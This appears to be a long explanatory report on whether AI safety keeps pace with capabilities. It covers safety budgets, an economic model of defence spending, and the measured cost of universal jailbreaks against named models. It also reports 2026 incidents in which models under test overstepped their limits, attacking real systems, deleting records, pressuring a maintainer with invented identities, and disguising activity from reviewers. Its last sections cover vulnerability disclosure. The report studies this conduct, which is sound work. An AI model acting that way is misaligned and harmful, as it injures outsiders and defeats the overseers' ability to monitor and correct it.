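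In September 2026, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposed three measurements to help the public follow AI development, including how a company divides its computing power. Anthropic published a snapshot of its own figures with the proposal. The computing power measurement is mainly meant to track the resources behind more capable models, but it could become the best available measure of safety effort if companies listed safety research separately and outsiders checked the split. Anthropic plans to let independent evaluators inside the company monitor such figures.

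### Grants and government budgets

Open Philanthropy, a foundation now called Coefficient Giving, made about $46 million in AI safety grants in 2023, by McAleese's count. That April, the British government announced £100 million in start-up funding for the taskforce that became AISI, which later reported its funding as £66 million a year. For the 2024 fiscal year, the US Congress allowed up to $10 million for AISI's American counterpart, since renamed the Center for AI Standards and Innovation.

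These sums were substantial by the standards of 2023, when Anthropic spent $433 million on computing and infrastructure, according to Josh You. Open Philanthropy's grants were about a tenth of that, and Britain's start-up money was more than a quarter. By the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic was spending nearly $10 billion a quarter, so AISI's £66 million would have covered less than a day of its spending.

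The industry as a whole is far larger. *Anthropic floats a pause on AI development* (Buntz, 2026) cites a Goldman Sachs estimate that investment in AI computing, data centres and power will total $7.6 trillion from 2026 to 2031. That averages nearly $1.3 trillion a year, though investment in the early years will probably be lower.

Such comparisons may overstate how neglected safety is. Most of a grant pays for people, while most of a computing bill pays for chips and electricity, much of which are used to serve customers. The company's bill also includes any computing its own safety researchers use. A government institute that tests models needs to spend far less than the companies that build them.

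Company donations are even harder to value. When Anthropic gave selected organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview to find software flaws, it committed $4 million in cash and up to $100 million in credits for using its models. The credits are valued at Anthropic's own prices, which may differ from what it pays for the computing.

Private funding for AI safety could soon grow substantially. Anthropic's seven co-founders have pledged to give away 80% of their wealth, and the company's flotation in November 2026 turned much of that wealth into shares they can eventually sell. Only part of the donated money will go to AI safety. Some critics expect donors who made their money at an AI company to favour technical research over groups that want to stop companies like it. If so, some kinds of safety work could get no more funding than before, even if total grants rise sharply.

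### What Anthropic's prospectus reveals

Anthropic's *Form S-1* (2026), the prospectus it filed in October before selling shares, offered the best chance yet to examine a leading AI company's accounts. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026) compares that first-half expense with revenue of $16.286 billion. The trade magazine that published Buntz's article put Anthropic's research and development spending at $9.74 billion for the same six months, more than Merck or Eli Lilly spent. The two expenses may overlap because AI research uses a lot of computing power, so adding them together could count some spending twice.

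Neither figure shows how much was spent on safety. US accounting rules require a company to report its total spending on research, but not what the research was for. Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger who follows AI safety closely, went through the filing in detail. The ten main findings he lists in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026) cover cash, computing contracts and control of the company, but do not include a safety budget, which he would probably have highlighted if the filing had disclosed one. One of the findings is that Anthropic plays down its willingness to make real sacrifices for safety.

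Lack of cash does not seem to limit Anthropic's safety work. By Mowshowitz's reading, the company had raised $141 billion and still had $131 billion, although it had also committed to spending about $800 billion on computing. In the third quarter it had revenue of $16.8 billion and an adjusted operating margin of 11%. Spending another 1% of revenue on safety would have cost $168 million and cut the margin to 10%. Shareholders would notice that, but the company could afford it. Experienced researchers and promising ideas may be harder to find.

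### Why there is no reliable ratio

Even a company that disclosed all its spending would have to decide what counts as safety. Training a model to follow instructions makes it less likely to do something dangerous and also makes it a better product. Protecting a model from theft keeps it from both criminals and competitors. The table shows an imaginary company that spends $10 billion a year on research and development. The first row uses the narrowest definition of safety, and each later row adds one kind of work.

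| Work counted as safety | Running total | Share of budget |
|---|---|---|
| Research on deception and loss of control | $0.2 billion | 2% |
| Plus trained refusals, filters and monitoring | $1 billion | 10% |
| Plus protection of models from theft | $2 billion | 20% |
| Plus training to follow instructions reliably | $4 billion | 40% |

All four percentages are defensible. The company could also double its reported share from 10% to 20% by moving the security department under its head of safety, without hiring anyone or making any model safer. If companies had to meet a spending target, some would surely do this.

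The share spent on safety also depends on the total used. A company that compares safety spending with its research budget will get a higher share than one that includes the cost of serving customers. The share can also fall quickly while safety spending rises. Josh You estimates that Anthropic's computing costs have grown about fourfold a year. If safety spending started at 10% of a total growing at that rate and doubled every year, after three years it would be eight times as large but only 1.25% of the total.

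### Whether slower growth means too little

McAleese's headcount grew by about 40% a year, while the hacking time horizon that AISI measures has been growing almost sixfold a year. Even if safety spending lags as badly as the headcount, that alone would not show that companies spend too little, because the best amount to spend may not rise in proportion to the threat.

In *The Security Cost of Intelligence*, Choi (2026) works out how the best amount of spending on defence changes for a firm that uses AI, such as a bank or a hospital, rather than a laboratory that builds it. The firm chooses how much AI to deploy, α, and how much to spend on defending it, d. The chance that an attack succeeds is α / (α + d), which rises as the firm deploys more AI and falls as it spends more on defence. A successful attack costs the firm λαθ, where θ is the capability of its AI and λ is the severity of the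 loss.

Choi's model assumes that firms give more capable systems wider access to data and more authority to act, which makes a breach worse. A firm that gave each system only the access its task required would weaken or eliminate this link between capability and harm. The model does not include the attacker's own AI.

For a given amount of AI, the firm wants to minimise its expected loss plus its defence bill:

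λθα² / (α + d) + d

Another unit of defence is worth buying as long as it prevents more than one unit of loss. The firm reaches the limit when λθα² / (α + d)² = 1, which gives α + d = α√(λθ). The best defence spending per unit of AI is therefore:

d / α = √(λθ) − 1

When λθ is 1 or less, even the first unit of defence costs at least as much as it saves, so the firm does best to spend nothing. The table shows what happens from four starting points if capability quadruples and the severity of losses stays the same.

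| λθ | Best defence per unit of AI | Growth in defence | Expected loss per unit of AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 → 1 | 0 → 0 | None | 0.25 → 1 |
| 1.21 → 4.84 | 0.1 → 1.2 | × 12 | 1.1 → 2.2 |
| 2.25 → 9 | 0.5 → 2 | × 4 | 1.5 → 3 |
| 4 → 16 | 1 → 3 | × 3 | 2 → 4 |

When capability rises fourfold, a firm that starts at 4 should only triple its defence spending per unit of AI. If a firm that starts at 1.21 kept pace with capability, its spending would rise from 0.1 to 0.4, which is only a third of what it needs. How fast spending should grow therefore depends on where the firm began.

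Growing losses do not prove underspending either, because past a certain point, preventing another dollar of loss costs more than a dollar. Expected losses rise in every row of the table, even though the firm always spends the best amount.

It is unclear which row describes real firms. Choi sets capability at 2 for illustration and scales the severity of losses to the average cost of a data breach in each industry, which puts λθ at about 1.4 for retail and 4 for healthcare. But the scale is arbitrary, and Choi warns against treating the numbers as estimates.

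Firms can also protect themselves by using less AI. In Choi's healthcare example, when capability rises from 1 to 2, the best amount of AI to deploy falls from 1.17 to 1.00, even though each unit is more useful. Choi calls this a deployment paradox. Laboratories can similarly delay a model. When OpenAI slowed its work on Astra in August 2026, it gave up time and possibly revenue for safety, and most of that loss would never appear in a safety budget.

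The formula also carries over less well to laboratories because it makes defence scale with the amount of AI in use. Some laboratory work does scale like that, such as running a filter on every conversation. But inventing a way to detect when a model is lying costs the same whether a thousand people use the model or a billion, and once one company has published the method, others can copy it at little cost. The best budget for such research might hardly grow as use of the model spreads, or might need to grow very fast if each generation of models defeated the previous method.

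A more direct test is whether the next dollar spent on safety would prevent more than a dollar of harm. If a disaster of the kind OpenAI's framework is meant to prevent would cost $500 billion, an extra $1 billion for safety pays for itself by lowering the chance of that disaster by 0.2 percentage points, before counting any deaths. That such a small reduction would be enough is the best reason to think more spending would be worthwhile. But nobody can measure a change in risk that small, so a company can also claim that its existing budget meets that standard.

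### Who bears the harm

Choi's basic model includes only the firm's own losses. An extended version adds the harm to customers, business partners and everyone else, which equals e times the firm's loss. The best spending for society then comes from replacing λ with (1 + e)λ:

d / α = √((1 + e)λθ) − 1

Suppose λθ is 4 and outsiders lose three times as much as the firm. The firm's best spending is still 1, but society's is 3. If λθ is only 0.64, the firm spends nothing, while society would want it to spend 0.6. In both cases the firm calculates correctly but spends less than society would want because it leaves out losses that it will not have to pay for.

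Economists call this a market failure, and it is a better argument that safety is underfunded than any comparison of growth rates. It probably applies more strongly to AI laboratories than to banks or hospitals, because if someone used a chatbot to help start an epidemic, almost all the victims would have no connection to the company that built it.

Competition on speed makes the problem worse, because safety work can delay a product and the first company to release a better model wins customers. Mowshowitz reads Anthropic's prospectus as saying that the company will lose to its rivals unless its AI learns to speed up the development of better AI. A company that believes this has a strong reason not to delay development for safety work.

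Anthropic's prospectus contains 69,800 words on risks to investors and little about risks to anyone else, according to *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors* (Chakravorti, 2026). Chakravorti traces the prospectus to the railway manias and argues that AI needs a second prospectus, written for the public. The word count is weak evidence of Anthropic's attitude, since the law requires a prospectus to inform investors. But California's safety law and the EU's code require no disclosure on that scale for the people AI might harm.

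People who trust the market more reply that unsafe companies already face lawsuits, lost customers and damaged reputations. Courts are hearing a growing number of these lawsuits. The Future of Life Institute describes a wave of wrongful-death claims against companies including OpenAI and Google, which allege that chatbots encouraged or affirmed users' self-harm before their suicides. Business customers also have reason to want safe products, since a company that gives an AI agent access to its files and payment systems will worry about what the agent might do there. According to Buntz, business customers have driven most of Anthropic's growth.

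Choi's model partly supports this reply. In its financial services example, λ is 1.25 and the best deployment is 1.84. If better access controls cut λ to the retail level of 0.71, the best deployment rises to 2.62, or 42% more AI. A lab that made its models easier to contain could therefore sell more of them.

Anthropic's legal form is also meant to help. As a public benefit corporation, Anthropic must balance its shareholders' financial interests against the interests of people its conduct materially affects and its stated purpose of developing AI responsibly. Trustees with no financial stake in the company can generally elect a majority of the board. But under Delaware law only shareholders can sue to enforce the balancing duty, so someone harmed by a criminal who used Claude could not sue to enforce it.

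These incentives work best when the victim is a customer or can prove which product caused the harm. They work badly when someone uses AI to attack a person who isn't a customer, because investigators can rarely trace an attack to a particular model. They also weaken as the damage grows, because a company cannot pay out more than it is worth, and any damage beyond that costs its owners nothing. Customers also care about price as well as safety. Mustafa Suleyman, the head of AI at Microsoft, has called Anthropic "extremely expensive" and said that many people were urgently looking for alternatives.

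The market therefore probably pays for substantial work on reliability and data protection, but too little on rare disasters and on crimes against people who never bought the product. If governments step in, how much AI use they would allow depends on what else they can control. In Choi's financial example, where outsiders lose as much from a breach as the firm does, a regulator who could only limit the firm's AI use would cut deployment from 1.84 to 0.26. A regulator who could also set the firm's defence spending would allow about 0.53, twice as much.

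## How well safeguards and containment have held

Safeguards against misuse and the containment of models during testing or training both faced hard tests in 2026. The best safeguards performed much better than containment did.

### The price of a universal jailbreak

In July 2026, the nonprofit research group FAR.AI published *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026), which estimated the cost of breaking the safeguards of four leading models: Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, Google DeepMind's Gemini 3.1 Pro and xAI's Grok 4.5. The tests covered chemical weapons, biological weapons, radiological and nuclear weapons, explosives, and hacking.

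The researchers prepared 72 harmful requests for each subject. Half asked for technical details with little or no innocent use, and half made the harmful purpose obvious. The researchers then assembled 1,500 candidate attacks from 67 building blocks, most adapted from publicly shared methods. Software generated 1,000 of the attacks by combining blocks at random, and one experienced tester designed the other 500.

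An attack counted as a universal jailbreak if the model gave relevant, usable help on at least 75% of the requests in any one subject. Running every attack on every request would have cost too much, so the researchers dropped weak attacks early. An attack had to succeed on at least half of eight requests, and then on at least half of another 24, before they ran it on all 72.

| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random attacks | Universal jailbreaks among the tester's 500 attacks | Average cost to find one by random search |
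|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | Over $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | Over $14,000 |

The costs for Grok and Gemini are simple averages: what the random search cost, divided by the number of universal jailbreaks it found. But a real attacker needs only one, so Timm and colleagues also estimated what it would cost to find the first:

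cost ≈ price per attempt × candidates tried before one works × attempts per candidate

This imaginary attacker tries each candidate on eight requests, drops it if it fails on more than half, and tests the survivors for reliability on about a hundred requests. The estimate also allows for near-duplicates, because ten successful attacks that are variations on one idea expose a single weakness, which an attacker will take longer to find than any of ten separate ones. By this method, a universal jailbreak cost between $102 and $206 for Grok and between $307 and $581 for Gemini, depending on the subject.

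The figure for the two strongest models, $14,200, is a minimum cost. If 1,000 random attacks produce no universal jailbreak, then with 95% confidence fewer than about 3 in 1,000 such attacks would work, so an attacker should expect to try more than 300. Timm and colleagues calculated the minimum from that number of attempts. It is the same for every model and subject in which their random search found nothing, so it depends more on how far they searched than on how strong the safeguards are. The true cost could be slightly higher or unlimited.

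One of those subjects was biology, where the random search found no universal jailbreak for any of the four models, even Grok. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), FAR.AI's announcement of the results, leaves out this exception when it describes a $58 attack on Grok as working in every domain. However, the biology result may make the safeguards look stronger than they are. When the researchers checked their automated graders against human judgement, they found that the graders had missed a third of the successful attacks in biology. At that rate, an attack that worked every time would score about 67% on average, below the 75% threshold. Reaching the threshold was still possible, since ten of the tester's attacks had done so in biology on the older Grok 4.3.

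The test has other limits. FAR.AI did not check whether the models' answers were accurate, and its cost figures assume the attacker has its software. Most importantly, it left out attacks that adapt to a model's responses, which cost more but work better against strong defences. AISI had published an automated method for generating universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems in February 2026. So FAR.AI's result shows that Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol resist common, cheap attacks, but it doesn't show whether they would resist a determined expert.

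### Why both sides can use the result

People who think safety can keep up have good reason to cite the two models whose safeguards held. Timm and colleagues attribute this to more than a year of work on layered defences, in which one layer can catch what another misses. Anthropic introduced these defences in May 2025 and OpenAI in July 2025. Both companies have described their methods publicly, so others could adopt them without a scientific breakthrough. Grok and Gemini were easy to break because of their makers' choices about safeguards.

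The same table supports the opposite view, because an attacker can choose the model with the weakest safeguards among those capable enough for the job. If Grok 4.5 was capable enough, the lowest price in July 2026 was $58, however robust Anthropic's and OpenAI's models were. Making Gemini as robust as Claude would not have changed that. Making Grok that robust instead would have raised the lowest price to $278, and it would have passed $14,000 only if both had improved. Even then, an attacker could have turned to downloadable models, whose safeguards anyone can remove.

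The average safeguard could improve steadily while the easiest way to get dangerous help stayed the same. New model versions don't reliably block it. Grok 4.5 resisted the biology attacks that had worked on Grok 4.3, but in the other four subjects the tester's attacks produced about as many universal jailbreaks as before, or more.

Kapoor and Narayanan, who rely more on resilience than on restricting models, might draw a third conclusion, that a $58 jailbreak is a good reason to put effort into patching software and screening DNA instead. They would agree that safeguards across the industry are lagging but dispute how much that matters.

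### How long AISI's experts needed

AISI measures safeguards by how long its experts take to break them. The clearest comparison is between two leading systems released six months apart, some time in 2024 and 2025. AISI tested both on requests for help with biological misuse. The experts broke the older system's safeguards in 10 minutes with a weakness that was already public, but they needed more than seven hours to break the newer system's and had to invent a universal jailbreak.

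A 40-fold increase in six months implies a doubling time of about five weeks, far faster than the growth AISI has measured in hacking ability. But two systems are too few to establish a trend, and AISI did not name them, so they may have come from different companies. Companies' safeguards against biological misuse are also among their strongest. AISI found safeguards on other subjects much easier to break, and even within one subject, some harmful requests needed no jailbreak.

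Seven hours is also only one working day. By December 2025, AISI had found universal jailbreaks for every system it had tested, and the answers it extracted were nearly as accurate as those of a similar model without safeguards. FAR.AI's later failure to break two models is consistent with this, because FAR.AI recombined known attacks while AISI's experts could invent new ones. A novice would need far longer than an expert, so safeguards that fail in a day against AISI may still stop most people who would misuse a model.

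AISI found almost no link between how capable a model is and how hard it is to trick. In data from a public competition to attack AI agents, differences in capability accounted for only about 10% of the differences in robustness (R² = 0.097). This suggests that progress in capability alone will do little to improve safety. AISI concluded that the strength of a safeguard depends mostly on how much effort a company puts into it.

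Good safeguards can delay misuse, but AISI does not expect them to prevent it permanently, because the cost of building a model with a given ability falls quickly and someone will eventually build one without safeguards. AISI uses the term "adaptation buffer" for the period between when defenders learn of an ability and when attackers can easily use it. By that standard, a safeguard succeeds if it holds until hospitals and software makers are ready.

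Even a strong filter works only when it is running. ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blog post on the report's security content, points out that Anthropic disclosed an eleven-month gap in its classifiers, the filters that screen conversations for dangerous content. The company had not noticed the gap earlier, and its assessment of the risk from known chemical and biological weapons became less favourable as a result. Outside tests of the filters themselves would not reveal this kind of failure.

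### The dispute over Fable 5

The export controls that took Claude Fable 5 off the market in June 2026 grew out of a disagreement about how serious one jailbreak was. According to *Fable 5 Restrictions Lifted & OpenAI Limits GPT-5.6 Release*, a newsletter from the nonprofit Center for AI Safety, Anthropic released the model to the public on 9 June, and the US government barred non-US citizens from using it on 12 June. The ban also covered Claude Mythos, a version that Anthropic offered without the safeguards and only to trusted organisations. Anthropic could not tell citizens from non-citizens, so it suspended access for everyone.

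Amazon had reportedly found a way to make Fable 5 search for software flaws, which the safeguards should have blocked. Anthropic called the jailbreak "narrow" and said it gave attackers no more help than they could get from other public models. After Anthropic and the government worked together on a system to detect and block such attempts, the government lifted the restrictions on 30 June. Users regained access the next day.

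Anthropic's defence repeated the attacker's-choice argument that fixing one model achieves little if others offer the same help. The argument is sound if other models do offer that help, but this is least certain for a newly released leading model, which may find flaws that the others miss. When Anthropic restored access, it asked for a shared standard for judging how serious a jailbreak is. The government had also asked OpenAI to hold back GPT-5.6, and OpenAI wanted a repeatable process.

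Under FAR.AI's 75% rule, a jailbreak that works for only one kind of task would not count as universal, even if an attacker needed it only for that task. FAR.AI also tested Fable 5 about two weeks after its return, so the clean result applies to the repaired model. The repair was quick, and the government withdrew its order 18 days after issuing it. But the public had no access in the meantime, so defenders lost the use of the model along with attackers.

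### Models that reached real systems

Between July and September 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, AISI, Meta and Google disclosed or confirmed that models under test had acted on real outside systems. In most of the cases with published details, the testers had asked the model to break into a simulated target, and it went on to attack a real system.

OpenAI disclosed on 21 July that its models had attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, according to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*. Constellation Research's *UK's AISI finds 19 instances where Anthropic's Mythos, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol tried* lists a postmortem that pointed to a lack of visibility into what AI agents were doing. The article also notes that Hugging Face used GLM 5.2, an AI model from the Chinese company Z.ai, in its defence.

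Anthropic paused all its cyber evaluations on 23 July, Forkast reported, and a week later it disclosed three incidents of its own. It had found them by searching about 141,000 records of past tests. In August, while gathering records for METR, it found a fourth, which dated from January. It then scanned about 481 million records and found nothing else as severe.

All four incidents happened in exercises built by the same outside partner, which Forkast names as Irregular. The instructions told the models that they had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left them connected. Anthropic gives these accounts of what they did:

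- Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. Fifteen real systems installed it, and the model used login details from one of them to enter a security company's database.
- Claude Opus 4.7 confused a real company with the fictional target of the same name, copied user data in bulk and deleted records.
- An unreleased research model broke into the accounts of unrelated outsiders, then stopped when it recognised that they were real.
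- An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems after it had tried and failed to abandon its task.

Days later, on 28 July, AISI's security team noticed unusual data leaving a test system. According to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), the institute had run one exercise 122 times with seven models. In 10 of those runs, the models took 19 actions in total against real people and organisations. In the worst case, Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a public software project and used invented identities to press the volunteer in charge to accept it. The volunteer refused. AISI found no evidence of real-world harm, but said that several cases came close and that avoiding harm in them depended on human vigilance.

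Mythos 5 accounted for most of the cases, overstepping in 9 of its 43 runs (21%). GPT-5.6 Sol overstepped in 1 of 35 (3%), and the other five models in none of their 44 combined runs. These rates come from a hard hacking exercise with the usual safeguards switched off, and AISI warned that it could not say how likely such behaviour is elsewhere.

Less is public about the other two companies, Meta and Google. Both confirmed break-ins by their models during tests, according to CNN's *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing* (August 2026) and The Indian Express' *Gemini hacked three companies in first known breakout by Google's AI* (September 2026).

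AISI's involvement makes it unlikely that the incidents were a stunt to advertise powerful products, a possibility that some commentators raised, according to the law firm Pinsent Masons. AISI is a government institute with nothing to sell, and it published an account of its own mistakes. Most of the actions it recorded came from a model whose maker had reason not to want them publicized.

### Human error and model behaviour

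People made mistakes in both sets of tests that have detailed public accounts. Anthropic's partner accidentally left a connection open. AISI deliberately opened one so that models could download tools, but did not tell them what was off limits. It also made errors in some task descriptions, which gave the model reason to think no permitted solution existed.

AISI's explanation for allowing internet access is the most direct evidence in this episode that safety practice fell behind models' abilities. The institute had judged the risk acceptable for earlier models, and it admitted that it had not revisited that judgement quickly enough as models improved. The same set-up had become more dangerous because the models were more capable, not because anyone had weakened a precaution. In October, AISI's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) stated more generally that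 AI progress had outpaced several practices for managing risk and overseeing the most capable systems.

Anthropic now attributes its models' attacks to biased reasoning, in which a model interprets the evidence in whatever way lets it continue, and to recklessness in pursuit of a task. Configuration mistakes don't explain why the models attacked. Anthropic at first described its incidents as closer to operational failures, because the models kept writing that they were in a simulation, but it withdrew that explanation in September after further work.

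Experiments support the new account. Anthropic restarted Mythos 5 from points partway through the incident and changed the evidence it saw. When shown clearer signs that the systems were real, the model more often acknowledged that it might do harm, but it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Separate copies of the model, shown the same evidence without the history of the task, were much more likely to conclude that the systems were real. The research model that had stopped by itself probably did so by chance, since it continued the attack in most reruns.

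Anthropic also rebuilt the situation as a safe simulation to compare models. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and the newer Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1 did so about 30% of the time. Anthropic suspects that better training explains at least part of the improvement. But the newer models took harmful actions only after correctly stating that their surroundings were simulated, so they may have become more careful or better at recognising a test. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about which explanation is right. This matters because a model that behaves well only when it suspects a test would behave worse in real use than tests could show.

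Newer models have not improved in every respect. In September, AISI reported that GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned attacks of this kind in simulations more often than OpenAI's earlier models.

### Repairs, pauses and restarts

Anthropic responded by adding monitoring, isolating its test environments more strictly, and setting requirements for outside partners that run unreleased models without cyber safeguards. It also checked whether its defences would have caught the original incidents. The new monitors that block actions in real time reliably caught such behaviour, and the filters that ship with Fable 5 would have stopped all three incidents that Anthropic studied in depth. A monitor that reviews records afterwards would have missed the most serious one, because the model's written reasoning led the monitor to treat the systems as simulated. Anthropic's usual pre-release checks had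 also given no warning, so it added tests with no permitted solution.

AISI stopped its riskiest cyber evaluations and set three conditions for restarting them: tighter control of internet access, monitoring during tests, and a new approach to designing tests. On 1 October, its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) announced that AISI had met these conditions and could resume most of its work. The safety failure had restricted independent testing of the most dangerous hacking abilities for about two months, while most development of new models continued.

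On 18 August, OpenAI announced a two-week halt to some of its reinforcement learning. It then paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model had gained limited access to the internet.

*Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) describes the rules OpenAI adopted afterward. Training of its most advanced models now runs without live internet access, and its strongest models continually test the containment for weaknesses. A central system can stop a job's model output within 35 seconds of an order to halt. OpenAI has also introduced safety cases, the kind of safety argument it proposed in September. It requires a review when a model moves from research to staff use, and another when it moves from staff use to release.

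The 35 seconds would help only after someone noticed a problem. Anthropic's incidents each involved between 10 and 34 hours of active work, and the January one went unnoticed for about seven months. AISI took up to three days to spot activity that had begun on 25 July, then shut everything down within an hour. In each case, detection took much longer than stopping the model would have. Cutting off internet access is probably the more valuable of OpenAI's changes, because it doesn't depend on someone noticing a problem.

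These pauses are some evidence both that safety is lagging and that companies keep their word. Companies that had weakened their pledges to pause still stopped some work when something went wrong, without waiting for every competitor to do the same. Cotra (2026) notes in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that Anthropic also reported slowing its reinforcement learning to improve safety. That counts against the view that competition makes any slowdown impossible.

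However, each pause followed a failure, whereas a pause pledge is supposed to stop work before a model escapes containment. OpenAI's research model reached the internet two months after the company disclosed the attack on Hugging Face, so OpenAI's first round of repairs was either incomplete or too slow.

The pauses were also too short to hold back abilities by much. If both had stopped all progress at OpenAI, for a total of 25 days, while abilities were doubling every 4.7 months, its models would have ended up only about 11% less capable than without the pauses. The real effect was smaller because the first pause covered only part of the company's training. Any benefit came from the repairs that staff made during the pauses.

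The incidents also lend some support to the view that defences will catch up. Most of the fixes were ordinary engineering, such as closing network connections and monitoring tests as they run. Anthropic believes that none of its incidents would have happened if its partner had isolated the models as intended. No model is known to have pursued a goal of its own in these tests. In Anthropic's four cases, the models kept to the exercise and did not try to hide their actions. AISI, however, saw Mythos 5 edit its earlier activity to look harmless after someone publicly challenged the malicious code.

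### Why METR thought the risk was low

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) argues that its models were unlikely to cause a catastrophe through misalignment. The company rated this risk "low", up from "very low" in its previous report. The argument rests partly on the claims that the models probably lack strong hidden abilities and that an unknown, severe flaw affecting all of a model's behaviour is very unlikely. If such a flaw existed, Anthropic thought its protections were only "somewhat likely" to prevent a catastrophe.

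In October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes assessed that argument for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). Their best guess was that the risk as of July had indeed been low, but they based this mainly on the models' limited abilities and much less on Anthropic's safeguards or training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that the company's methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version made them think its monitoring was weaker than the published evidence suggested.

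The review was fairly light. Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, and the company had the right to veto publication or remove passages but did neither. The criticism is more credible because Anthropic allowed it, and because METR didn't need to exaggerate to reach a conclusion that Anthropic liked.

For the question of pace, METR's reason matters more than its rating, because protection that comes from limited ability weakens as models improve, even if no company breaks a promise or cuts a budget. To keep the risk at the same level, developers would have to replace that protection with training, containment or monitoring that works on a more capable model before that model arrives. The incidents of 2026 suggest that containment was not ready to replace it. Monitoring may not be ready either. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*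 (2026) found in December that several of the properties that let people oversee AI systems are weakening.

Better evidence may be slow to come because, Cotra argues, there is no settled way to measure whether a model might try to escape human control. Companies publish alignment test scores, but outsiders can hardly tell whether training made a model safer or only taught it to pass the tests. If Cotra is right, an independent auditor could confirm that a company had followed its procedures without learning whether they work.

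METR gained much wider access for its next assessments, which examined how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's own research. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, again agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the July models was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold Anthropic had set as an early warning. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) omits most of the evidence METR found most informative, because Anthropic removed it on the grounds that it could help other developers move faster. METR could state its main conclusions about risk freely, but outsiders cannot check most of the evidence behind them.

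## Whether flaws are fixed before attackers use them

An AI model that can break into a network can also help defenders find and fix the network's weaknesses before attackers use them. Their success depends on several steps, and AI has sped up some of these far more than others.

### From discovery to attack

Someone who discovers a flaw in a program normally checks that it is real and reports it privately to the program's maintainers, who write and release a repair, called a patch. Around then, the flaw usually gets a number in a public catalogue, Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE). Every organisation that uses the program must then install the patch. Until an organisation does so, an attacker who has found the flaw independently can use it against them, and once the flaw is public, any other attacker can learn where to look.

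AI has sped up finding flaws more than any other step in fixing them. By 2 November 2026, Anthropic's models had found 37,966 possible flaws in open-source software, but outside security firms had checked only 6,376 of them, according to Anthropic's dashboard (Anthropic, 2026). AI can also draft patches, but maintainers still have to make sure they work and break nothing else. Installing patches is often the slowest step, because it depends on staff time and on shutting systems down. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (Murphy and Stone, 2025) cites a British government survey in which only 32% of businesses had a policy of installing security updates within two weeks.

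Attackers gain speed mainly after a patch comes out, because they can compare the old and new versions of the software to work out what was wrong. Greig (2026) reports in *Google: Vulnerability disclosures double to 10,000 per month as AI fuels exploitation* that Google's researchers found attackers are getting better at using AI to do this.

Attacks can begin very soon after a flaw is published. An estimated 100,000 healthcare providers use OpenEMR, a free medical-records program. In November 2026, the security firm VulnCheck published many flaws in the software and set up decoy copies in seven countries. *OpenEMR Electronic Health Record Platform Under Siege* (Baines, 2026) reports that attacks began within 24 hours of the first batch of flaws being published. Over the next 23 days, the decoys recorded more than 1,000 attacks on eight flaws, all from 12 internet addresses, so a handful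 of attackers may have been responsible.

### A hundred thousand flaws

VulnCheck counted 100,222 flaws published in 2026 by 13 November, according to the German AI news site KIberblick's *100.000 CVEs* (2026). Another tracker, CVE.ICU, counted 97,664 a day later, compared with 48,150 in all of 2025. In July, APNIC's *Rising CVEs in the AI epoch* (2026) gave an updated forecast of only about 66,000 for the whole year.

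Josh Bressers of VulnCheck attributes most of the increase to people searching for flaws with AI. Some of it comes from more complete record-keeping, because more organisations can now issue CVE numbers and catalogue flaws that would once have gone without one, according to Zero Day Clock, a public tracker.

Microsoft's monthly security releases show the same surge. Microsoft patched an average of about 100 flaws a month before June, then 975 in September and 1,415 in October, according to Hinton's *Vulnerability Counts Doubled. Exploited Flaws Rose 37%, Talos Says* (2026). October's total was higher than the total for any earlier full year, according to Krebs on Security's *Microsoft Patches More Than 1,400 Security Flaws* (October 2026). Attackers had used only one of the 1,415 flaws before Microsoft released the patches.

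These totals are a poor measure of danger because they count only flaws that defenders know about. The most dangerous flaws are those that only an attacker has found. Even a record number of patches protects only the customers who install them, and attackers can use the published flaws to target the rest. Talos, the Cisco security research unit whose figures Hinton reports, expects the surge to level off once AI has worked through the stock of old code.

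### What the exploited share shows

VulnCheck also reports that attackers exploit about 1.4% of flaws and that this share has stayed steady. Because the total is growing, a steady share means attackers exploit more flaws, even though people cite the figure as reassurance. At 1.4%, attackers would exploit 700 flaws out of 50,000 and 1,400 out of 100,000.

That calculation requires the exploited flaws to come from the same group as the published ones, and in VulnCheck's figure they do not. *State of Exploitation 1H-2026* (Garrity, 2026) takes the 495 flaws that attackers were first known to have exploited in the first half of 2026, whatever year the flaws were published, and divides that count by the number of flaws published in those six months. A flaw from 2021 that attackers first used in March 2026 therefore counts only among the exploited flaws. Zero Day Clock does not divide the two counts,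 partly because flaws now get ID numbers more easily, which inflates only the published count.

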